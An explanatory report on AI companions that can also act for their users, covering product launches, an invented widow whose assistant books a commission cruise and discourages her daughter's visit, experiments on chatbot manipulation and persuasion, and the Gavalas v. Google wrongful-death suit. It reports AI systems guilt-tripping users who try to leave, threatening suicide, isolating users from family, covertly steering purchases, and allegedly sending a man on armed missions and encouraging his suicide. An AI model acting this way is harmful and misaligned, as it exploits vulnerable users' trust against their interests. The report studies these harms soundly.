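# Emotional influence when a trusted AI assistant can also act for its user

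## What changes when a trusted assistant can also act

Some people talk to an AI assistant as they would to a friend, partner or counselor, while others give it errands such as booking a table, querying a bill or answering an email. For several years, different products served these two uses. During 2026, large AI companies began selling assistants that remember their users, talk with them at any hour, and also log in, pay and write messages for them. Such an assistant can help shape what a user wants and then act on it.

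A *companion* is an AI system that someone uses for a continuing, relationship-like exchange, whether or not the *provider* (the company that offers the system and sets how it behaves) sold it for that purpose. In *Me, myself and AI*, Muldoon and Mullally (2025) use a narrower definition that covers only personas designed to simulate social relationships, such as those on Replika and Character.ai. But they also note that people now consult general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about their relationships, mental health and life decisions, and the product's label hardly matters for influence.

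A *personal agent* carries out tasks using the user's accounts, money or identity. *Delegated authority* is the user's permission to do this, together with its limits. A *companion agent* is both a companion and a personal agent.

### Where the trust and the power come from

Memory lets an assistant return on Thursday to something its user mentioned on Monday. A consistent name and manner make the exchanges feel like conversations with one acquaintance rather than separate searches. Voice makes long conversations easy, even for people who type badly. The assistant is also available at three in the morning, when friends and children are asleep. Muldoon and Mullally attribute much of the appeal to a presence that "does not judge, tire, or withdraw."

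English-language companion apps had over 68 million monthly users in October 2025, by one estimate. In a survey of 1,160 people in the UK aged 18 to 24, two in five had used a companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, yet only one in four said they trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit." People evidently confide in systems they hesitate to call trustworthy, so answers about trust may understate how much users rely on an assistant. The survey did not cover older people, who may well differ.

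A language model by itself only produces text. Its power to act comes from developers, who connect it to *tools*, meaning other software that it can operate, such as a web browser or a calendar, and from the user, who adds logins and payment details. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, written when such systems were mostly prototypes, used this ability to act to distinguish agents from chatbots. In it, Silvio Savarese, chief scientist for AI research at the software company Salesforce, predicted a personal agent that could book a whole vacation while keeping track of a preference for window seats and a peanut allergy.

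The remembered details that make a companion feel close also make an agent competent, so a provider that improves one will tend to improve the other. Trust also serves both roles, since few people hand a credit card to a system they distrust. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Can AI Be Your Best Friend?*, drew the commercial conclusion that "a companion that you feel a bond with" might be the most plausible kind of agent, ahead of one modeled on a travel agent.

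*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study led from Google DeepMind, defined advanced assistants as agents that converse in ordinary language and that plan and carry out series of steps for their users. It expected these systems to serve as counselors and companions too, and warned against relationships that rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence." A companion agent can produce both, since someone who leaves it may lose a confidant and the system that pays their bills. This is one form of *dependency*, which means relying on an assistant for comfort or judgment in a way that makes the assistant hard to refuse or leave.

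### Who gains from handing over errands

Many people struggle most with practical tasks. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Its paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that fill in forms, track deadlines, and help with switching or canceling a contract. It singles out disabled people and those with limited English, for whom an assistant can read a web page aloud, translate it or cut the number of steps. But speech recognition works poorly with atypical speech, and some of the people who would benefit most lack the devices or the confidence to use an assistant.

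The British government is planning a "GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion," which Muldoon and Mullally say would start with guidance for people returning to work and might later complete forms, update driving license details and register people with a doctor. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes a broader claim about fairness. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) quotes Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, on offering everyone the support "that only the wealthiest have been able to afford." Simo was promoting a product, but her claim has some merit. A person who cannot use an airline's website has to rely on a relative, pay somebody, or stay home, so any rule that keeps an agent from acting also deprives its user of help.

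### From suggestion to execution

Ruth, an invented user, is 74 and widowed, and she talks to her assistant two hours a day. In one week, with her approval each time, the assistant books her a $4,800 cruise from a seller that pays commission, upgrades her to its own $250-a-month plan, and messages her daughter to decline a visit.

With an ordinary chatbot, the cruise would have started as a remark and might have gone no further. To act on it, Ruth would have had to find a cruise line's website or phone a travel agent, and she would have come across other ships and prices. Then she would have had to pick a cabin, look at the terms and enter her card number. All this might have taken an evening or a fortnight, long enough for a passing wish to fade. She might have mentioned the plan to her daughter, who might have asked whether she could afford it or offered to come along. These obstacles put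 time and other people between a suggestion and its effect, and a chatbot controls none of them. Most are ordinary parts of buying something, and nobody put them there to protect Ruth.

The sequence is shorter with a companion agent. The assistant suggests the cruise, Ruth says yes, and the assistant books it, all in one conversation. The DRCF calls this risk "action bundling." In its example, a shopping agent gathers personal data from several sources, compares products, recommends one, accepts the terms, starts the payment, passes data to third parties and sends confirmations, without presenting these to the user as separate decisions. The DRCF also describes "choice outsourcing," in which people leave the searching and comparing to the assistant and stop shopping around, and firms then compete more for a place in its recommendations than on quality or price.

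Ruth still has *confirmation*, the step where a user approves an action before the assistant takes it. Confirmation can establish that Ruth herself gave approval and saw the price, but not how she came to want the cruise. Everything she has heard about it may have come from the same system that is now asking for her approval.

Online shops removed most of this friction from payment years ago, and a saved card already makes an impulsive purchase easy anywhere. But a buyer goes to a shop to buy something, and she does not spend two hours a day telling it about her late husband. A stronger objection, which the DRCF itself supplies, is that an agent can widen the search by watching prices across many sites and pointing out better deals than the user would have found alone. The loss of comparison is therefore not inevitable, but depends on how the provider builds the agent and who pays for it,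 which is why the commission in Ruth's case matters.

An agent that runs all day can also raise a subject unasked, while a chatbot only responds to questions. The agent could bring up ships when Ruth hadn't been thinking about them.

### A scale of autonomy

The DRCF sorts AI services into five levels by how much a system does on its own. The right-hand column below shows what each level leaves to the user.

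| Level | What the system does | What stays with the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Performs one requested task, such as summarizing a document, with no memory, initiative or outside action | Every decision and every act |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools such as search or a calendar, proposes next moves | Carrying out the proposals |
| Operator | Handles a bounded job from start to finish, such as an expense claim, and reports back | Authorizing the job |
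| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work in many steps without constant prompts | Approving high-impact decisions |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Outer limits, such as a budget or an off switch |

Delegated authority increases with each row of the table, but unevenly. An operator, unlike an assistant, carries out tasks for the user. A collaborator also initiates them, so the user's role shrinks from requesting tasks to approving the important ones. Someone then has to decide which ones are important. A filter for "high-impact" actions would probably catch a $4,800 payment, but it might not catch a polite note to a daughter.

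The scale does not measure attachment. A companion app that only talks would rank low even if its users loved it, while an agent that files expenses for an indifferent accountant would rank higher. Assessing Ruth's situation requires measuring both her attachment and the assistant's permissions, because its influence comes from their relationship and the permissions determine what it can do.

In March 2026 the regulators placed most working systems at the assistant and operator levels and described the collaborator level as still mostly theoretical, but that assessment was soon out of date.

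### What products can do in December 2026

OpenAI's recent history shows how quickly chat assistants have gained the ability to act. In September 2025 the company introduced Instant Checkout, promising that shoppers could go "from chat to checkout in just a few taps." It soon shifted its focus to helping people find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). By August 2026 ChatGPT could find an available restaurant table and book it without the user leaving the chat, according to Komando's *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you* (2026).

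On September 29 OpenAI launched *dots*, agents that keep working after the user closes the app. Each dot runs on a separate cloud computer, where it can browse the web, and plugins connect it to over 4,000 apps. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes dots as colorful, fuzzy characters that users can name. The Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), invites users to think out loud with their dot in a voice call and promises that it will learn their preferences and way of thinking. A month later, dots began texting some American subscribers. According to *ChatGPT release notes* (OpenAI, 2026), a dot will send relevant updates on its own initiative but can text only its user.

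ChatGPT Wallet introduced payment on November 13. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) explains that the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number, so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. These measures are good protection against theft and error, but they offer little against a purchase the user has been talked into, because she will approve it herself.

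Since December 2, dots have been available worldwide on ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they will "find ways to help before you ask." For example, a dot might notice that a television the user bought has dropped in price and start a refund request once she approves. This behavior is close to the regulators' description of a collaborator. The Japanese news site oaoage's *dots* (2026) adds that a dot can now use saved passwords to log in to websites, after approval, and that US subscribers on both Plus and the more expensive Pro plan can use the Wallet. A new screen lists what the dot is watching and doing, and lets the user delete tasks.

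Users currently approve each purchase, but that may change. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the company ultimately wants agents to have more control, although some retailers ban them from their sites. In June, OpenAI and the card network Visa had already announced plans for agents that could buy things without a manual checkout each time. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), users would set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can buy from, and choose when it must ask for approval.

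Other companies are also releasing assistants that can act for their users. Meta launched its agent Muse on September 8, and Anthropic launched a research preview of Claude Duet on October 21, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (2026). Muse is free, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Amazon's Alexa, an earlier household voice assistant, could also shop, but only on Amazon (Fortune, 2026). Open-source agents such as OpenClaw also combine a persona with access to real accounts.

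All of these started as useful tools and added personality, whereas Replika started as a companion. In January 2025 its chief executive at the time, Eugenia Kuyda, told Kantrowitz of a plan to connect it to its users' other online services. Kuyda had modest tasks in mind: the companion might watch a film with the user, suggest a break from social media, or nudge her to call a friend. The plan was not mainly about booking travel or filling out forms. It is an early example of a company giving a companion more reach into the daily lives of users who already had a bond with it. Such influence can also push people toward each other, as the suggested phone call would.

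Ruth's week is only a little ahead of current products. Her two hours of daily talk would fit within the three hours of voice conversation that OpenAI allows on Plus. A subscription of $250 a month is more plausible than it sounds, since Telecompaper's *OpenAI introduces dot personal agents, ChatGPT collaboration tools at developers day* reports a new top tier at $500. The total cost of Ruth's subscription would pass the price of the cruise in the twentieth month. The most speculative part of the story is an assistant upgrading its own plan, and the least speculative is the message to the daughter. Newsroom America reports that when the journalist Casey Newton tried out a dot named Kicker, it declined a radio show's request because of a clash in Newton's schedule. That is convenient for a busy reporter, but Ruth's message keeps away the person most likely to ask about the subscription and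 the cruise. The message also costs nothing, so no spending cap or card check would apply to it.

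## Experiments on emotional pressure and persuasion by AI

Ruth's story is based on the assumption that an assistant can sway the person who talks to it every day. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by measuring whether a chatbot can keep someone talking after a goodbye, increase a donation, influence a choice between products or change a political opinion. One group also spent a month trying to make people attached to a model. Most of these studies are randomized trials, in which researchers randomly assign each person a version of the chatbot, so any difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot.

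### After the goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched old chat logs for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl" and found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot active since 2008, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. A provider can therefore use goodbyes to tell when users are about to leave, especially the keenest users, who say goodbye most often.

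Next the team tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, although the paper's abstract describes the 1,200 goodbyes as "real farewells." In each conversation, GPT-4o and the companion exchanged four messages, followed by a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The team repeated this 200 times per app. Two authors then sorted the replies by hand, looking for *manipulation*, which in this field means influence that exploits a weakness or hides its aim instead of giving reasons. They identified six tactics.

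PolyBuzz used at least one of the tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, used none in 200 replies, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without these tactics. Flourish is a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the other companies had asked for these tactics or whether their models had learned them in training.

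The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted online for 15 minutes with "Jessie," a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The software had them send a goodbye and told them they could end the chat or carry on once Jessie replied. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. In a later study, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange from a fictional company's app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

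| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterward | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim of need ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demand for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Teaser ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
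| Pretended force ("Grabs you by the arm") | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The abstract reports a rise in engagement of "up to 14×." This refers to the number of messages people sent after the teaser, which averaged 3.60 compared with 0.23, so it is a large multiple of a very small number. The teaser kept people in the app 82 seconds longer.

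Questionnaires filled in afterward suggest that people stayed after the teaser because they were curious about what Jessie had to tell them. Neither enjoyment nor guilt appeared to explain why people stayed. Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but spent no more time chatting, which suggests quick retorts. These explanations depend on what people remembered feeling, so they are less certain than the counts in the table. The researchers also read 250 of the chats in which people had kept writing. Three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST" just after Jessie had pretended to grab them by the arm.

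In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it can work without an established relationship. The experiment did not test how the same line would affect someone who had been confiding in Jessie for months.

The last column of the table shows the backlash. Claims of need and pretended force put readers off the app and made them more willing to warn others and to say that the company deserved a lawsuit, although even pretended force scored only 37 out of 100 on the lawsuit question. The teaser held people longest and provoked no measurable backlash. A company that dropped whatever annoyed its users would therefore keep the tactic that works best, which is one argument for laws against obstructing users who try to leave.

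### Companions that ask for care

Short experiments reveal little about how such pressure feels in a long relationship. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps, while others dated general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

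The companions often presented themselves as needy. One student told ChatGPT, which he used as his companion, that he was tired of studying. ChatGPT replied that it wondered whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" when his life got better, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to its professed worries. A 20-year-old woman said good morning to her companion and told him she loved him. He kept asking whether she meant it, and she recalled, "I kept swearing, but he just wouldn't believe me."

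When another participant argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her until she won him back. The arguments used up her free daily messages, "and then you have to pay for more." This is the closest example in the study to emotional pressure producing a sale, though the decision to pay was still hers.

Several AI companions competed with the people in their users' lives. When one woman traveled to see her human boyfriend, her companion sent a notification asking, "why are you with a person and not me right now?" That companion could only message its user, whereas Ruth's assistant can also write to her daughter. In another case, a possessive character on Character.ai told a woman who tried to leave, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The message frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

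Chen and Hiniker call these methods "relationship-based deceptive patterns," meaning interface designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to build and maintain relationships. They conclude that companies design companions to keep their users. The chats show what the companions wrote, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies intended. For example, a user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. The study also cannot establish how common these patterns are, because its 16 participants were volunteers who chose their own excerpts, and a few had already written publicly about their relationships. Some participants were glad to have their companions. One autistic man felt that his companion understood him better than his family did, and he thought the $40 he paid was worth it for his mental health.

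### A month with a friendlier model

Interviews cannot separate the effect of a companion from the reasons someone sought it out. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, dealt with this by assigning the relationship at random. They started from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and trained a "steering vector," a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. If *h* is the activity as the model writes and *v* is the vector, the altered model works with

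*h* + λ*v*

and the researchers choose λ. At λ = 1 the model jokes, claims to have feelings and takes a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as usual. The researchers used five settings, much as a drug trial compares doses.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

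On a 100-point scale, participants initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, increased. Sadness at the end of conversations averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single chat, although participants were not randomly assigned between trials.

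Kirk's team also asked about reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice. The relationship-seeking versions raised it by only 2.7 points, while discussing personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6. Giving the AI access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, which is surprising given how much companies promote memory. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions as more personalized even when those versions had no memory, so a friendly model may seem to remember people anyway.

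About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers read as a sign of dependency forming. Compared with cold versions and political topics, a relationship-seeking version used for personal talk produced roughly one extra case of this pattern for every 11 people. A later section takes up the separate question of whether such dependency would make someone's approval of a purchase less free. Participants showed no detectable gain in emotional or social health over the month, and those who discussed personal matters finished very slightly worse off than those who discussed politics.

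The strongest attachment came at a moderate setting, λ = 0.5, and at λ = 1 the model began to put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, more than halfway to the setting that produced the strongest attachment. The measured effects are mostly modest, but the participants had limited exposure to the model. Ruth talks to her assistant for two hours a day, at least twelve times as long as they did.

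### Donations and purchases

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The AI shifted opinions further than laypeople, champion debaters or professional canvassers did.

In the last of the four experiments, professional canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, tried to raise money for Save the Children. The 18 canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had collected over £800,000 for the charity. The model was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were writing to a person or a machine. After a chat of about ten minutes, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted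 about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the increase the canvassers achieved.

The AI's advantage seems to lie in quantity. In the policy conversations, it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the best debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. So a model can be very persuasive without any emotional pressure, by supplying more reasons than the other person can check.

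Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were strangers to the people they persuaded, and that an AI might not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts. For Ruth, that could be her daughter, but by now it could also be the assistant.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants with a hidden aim that ran against the user's interest, whereas the fundraising model had an obvious aim and a good cause. Some of the 233 participants read about a shopper who wanted a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or an online clothing store, and rated four options for each. One option suited the shopper. The others were a product that looked like a scam, an over-budget product with needless features, and a cheap one that required a subscription that would cost more in the end. Participants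 then discussed the options with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. The model was neutral for a third of the participants. For the rest, it had secret instructions to promote one of the harmful options, and in half of those cases it also had a list of psychological tactics.

People switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral assistant, 61.4% with the assistant that had only a hidden aim, and 59.6% with the one that also used the added tactics. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the hidden aim, but the effect size in the results, Cohen's *h* of 0.68, fits the figures used here.) Other participants worked through emotional dilemmas, such as a quarrel with a close friend, where the options were ways of coping. They switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant and about 42% with either manipulative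 one.

Giving the model the list of tactics made almost no difference to how many people switched. Telling it what to promote was enough, so a provider could cause this kind of harm without anybody writing a manipulative script. Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the shopping scenarios, signs of an ulterior motive were mentioned by 13% of those who used the assistant without the tactics and 29% of those who used the one with them.

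Nobody in this trial spent any money, and people may be more careless with an imaginary shopper's budget than with their own. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues screened out people with physical or mental health conditions, which excluded many *vulnerable users*, people whose age, illness, grief, isolation or dependency makes harmful influence more likely or more damaging.

Sabour's team ordered its models to mislead people. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how far models resort to such methods in a wider range of situations. CogManip is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, with 1,000 scenarios in five areas, including emotional support and consumer advice. In each scenario, the model under test has a four-turn conversation with GPT-4o, which plays a user with particular weaknesses. GPT-4o also scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each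 of 15 strategies, including flattery, false urgency, encouraging dependency and emotional blackmail.

Of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the worst average totals, all above 30 out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored clearly lower although it is about as capable, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative. Instructions affected some models. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue goals such as steering the user or increasing dependence raised its scores for encouraging dependency and for emotional blackmail, while telling it to respect the user's autonomy lowered both scores by more than a point. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction changed how well the simulated user resisted.

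No humans took part in these conversations, so the scores describe what models write, not how it affects people. Yue and colleagues report that the simulated user resisted less as manipulation increased (a correlation of −0.89). But the user's responses were one model's impression of how a person would behave, and the same model graded them.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hidden persuasion had much less effect in everyday use, at least in politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, and their trust in it rose a little. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue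 against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of this group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the question, those effects would have been shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

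The covert version brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Its arguments were short and had little effect. The views of people who received at least one shifted by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Timing may explain part of the difference from the open conversation, whose effect the researchers measured immediately, while many of the covert remarks were weeks old. Users of the covert version also found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

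These results are reassuring about secret political campaigns, but they apply poorly to shopping. Few people bring up basic income with an assistant, while people who use one for errands mention purchases all the time, and an agent that can message first can raise the subject itself. In the open conversation, the chatbot changed participants' minds even though they rated it as far more intent on persuading them than one that had talked about autumn. A label saying that an assistant is trying to sell something may therefore protect people less than one would hope.

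### A bond without power, and money without a bond

| Trial | What the researchers measured | Contact with the AI before the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Time and messages after a goodbye | 5 or 15 minutes |
| Kirk and colleagues | Attachment, reliance and wellbeing | Four weeks of short daily chats |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Real money, up to £1 | One chat of about 10 minutes |
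| Sabour and colleagues | Ratings of imaginary purchases and of ways of coping | One chat of at least 10 turns |
| Velez and colleagues | Political opinion | Twelve weeks of everyday use |

None of the trials reported here studied people who had a lasting bond with an AI that could also act for them. The participants who gave real money had only just met the AI, and those who grew attached to it were never asked for money. In every trial the AI could only talk or look things up, so participants took any later action themselves.

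It is also unclear whether a bond makes persuasion stronger. In the political trial, people who already trusted the assistant moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those who did not moved by 0.021, but the difference could well be due to chance. The teaser did not work better after longer acquaintance, although the comparison was only between five minutes and fifteen. Kirk's participants reported relying more on a friendlier model, but nobody tested whether they would let it choose their holiday.

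The case for worrying about the power to act is stronger, because persuasion fades. In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. When the team offered the donation group a new £1 after about four and a half months, the earlier chat no longer had a detectable effect on what people gave. But the charity kept the first donations, because people had made them on the spot. If an ordinary chatbot suggests a cruise, Ruth has to stay persuaded for the evening or fortnight it takes to book, while a companion agent needs her agreement only when she confirms. The trials do not show how much of the effect remains after one night, which matters most here. They also involved £1 that the researchers had provided, and Ruth might be much more careful with $4,800 of her own savings.

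## Gavalas v. Google: a lawsuit over a chatbot treated as a wife

Researchers cannot ethically run a trial in which a distressed person falls in love with a chatbot and then gets dangerous instructions from it, so evidence about such cases comes from court papers and journalism. On March 4, 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in California over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, posed as his son's wife, sent him on armed "missions" and finally encouraged him to kill himself. According to Fortune (2026), it was the first such suit over Gemini, though families had already sued over ChatGPT and Character.AI.

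Nobody disputes that Jonathan Gavalas talked to Gemini or that he died by suicide on October 2, 2025. Most other details of the case come from his father's complaint, which quotes selected messages but doesn't include full transcripts.

### From shopping advice to "missions"

The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* gives the fullest account of what the father alleges. In August 2025 Jonathan was asking Gemini about video games, shopping and travel. On August 12 he tried Gemini Live, a voice mode that responds to emotion in the user's voice, and told it that night, "you're way too real." The next day Google gave Gemini a memory of past conversations. Two days later he began paying $250 a month for access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model.

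He got voice, memory and a new model within three days, so the timeline doesn't establish which mattered. Memory had little effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but that involved only short daily chats.

After the upgrade, the chatbot became "Xia." It claimed to be a "fully-sentient" superintelligence, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, and by September it was calling Jonathan its husband. It allegedly warned him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. Jonathan worked with his father every day in the family's debt relief business. If he believed the warning, he could no longer trust the person best placed to contradict the chatbot. The polite note from Ruth's assistant to her daughter would have had a milder version of the same effect.

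The father alleges that in late September Gemini sent Jonathan on a 90-minute drive to a storage center near Miami International Airport. It told him to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, which would become the chatbot's body, and cause a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the evidence and any witnesses. He brought knives. The companies and addresses were real, but no truck came. On October 1 the chatbot sent him back to fetch a medical mannequin from one of the storage rooms, but he could not get it. The next day it presented suicide as a way for them to be together, and according to the complaint it kept encouraging him after he wrote that he was terrified.

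His father calls these last days a "four-day descent" in which Google's product turned a "vulnerable user" into an "armed operative in an imagined war," as Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports.

### Google's answer

In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offers the family sympathy and concedes that AI models "are not perfect." It says it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times." A company representative told the Miami Herald that the conversation was fantasy role-playing.

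The father's lawyers answer the role-play defense by quoting a message in which Jonathan asked whether this was a role-playing experience and Gemini answered, "No." They also allege that he never asked for the persona. But The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*, which draws on the complaint and on transcripts seen by the Wall Street Journal, reports that Jonathan gave the chatbot its name. A user who names a character may well have started a game, but Jonathan's two long drives to a storage center suggest that he took the story seriously by late September.

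Joel Gavalas also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that Google never restricted it, even after Jonathan had uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying. The number of flags is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same system flags thriller writers or people researching a news story. Still, if the flags and the hotline referrals both occurred as described, Google's software repeatedly detected signs of trouble, and Gemini responded by continuing to send text.

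In court, Google has relied mainly on free speech. *Father Claims Gemini Encouraged Son's Delusion, Suicide* (Mealey's, 2026) lists the claims as wrongful death, a survival action (which carries on the dead man's own claim) and breach of California's unfair competition law. The father also argues that Gemini is a defective product. In mid-May Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the complaint, despite its allegations about design, is really about Gemini's output, and that product liability law covers tangible things rather than ideas and their effect on listeners (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). Google also argued that the father had alleged no basis for his unfair competition claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

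The father's side replied in June that "Gemini's outputs are not speech at all," according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). Google answered in mid-July, calling Gemini's decisions about when to refuse a request "editorial judgments" and adding that the First Amendment also protects people's use of expressive tools, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). As of early December 2026, the judge appears not to have ruled.

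Google has faced this question before, when a Florida mother sued it and Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway found that the companies had failed to show, at that early stage, that free speech barred the case (Reuters, *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide*, 2025). That decision does not bind a court in California. The companies settled in January 2026 (Axios, *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, 2026), so no trial tested the claims. None of the claims reported in the Gavalas case rests on undue influence, a legal ground for undoing a transaction, which a later section covers.

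### How far to trust the story

When a judge considers a motion to dismiss, she assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. A victory for the father at this stage would therefore not confirm his account. The court tests the facts later, using the full chat logs and witnesses.

Jonathan's life was also in trouble before he spoke to Xia. The father's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told the Miami Herald that Jonathan had no history of mental illness. But the newspaper found county records of a domestic violence charge from the night in January 2025 when his wife told him she wanted a divorce. A few months later the mortgage payments stopped. Because of these troubles, nobody can tell from this one case what would have happened to him without Gemini. They do not excuse the chatbot, since a provider should expect people in his position to be at risk.

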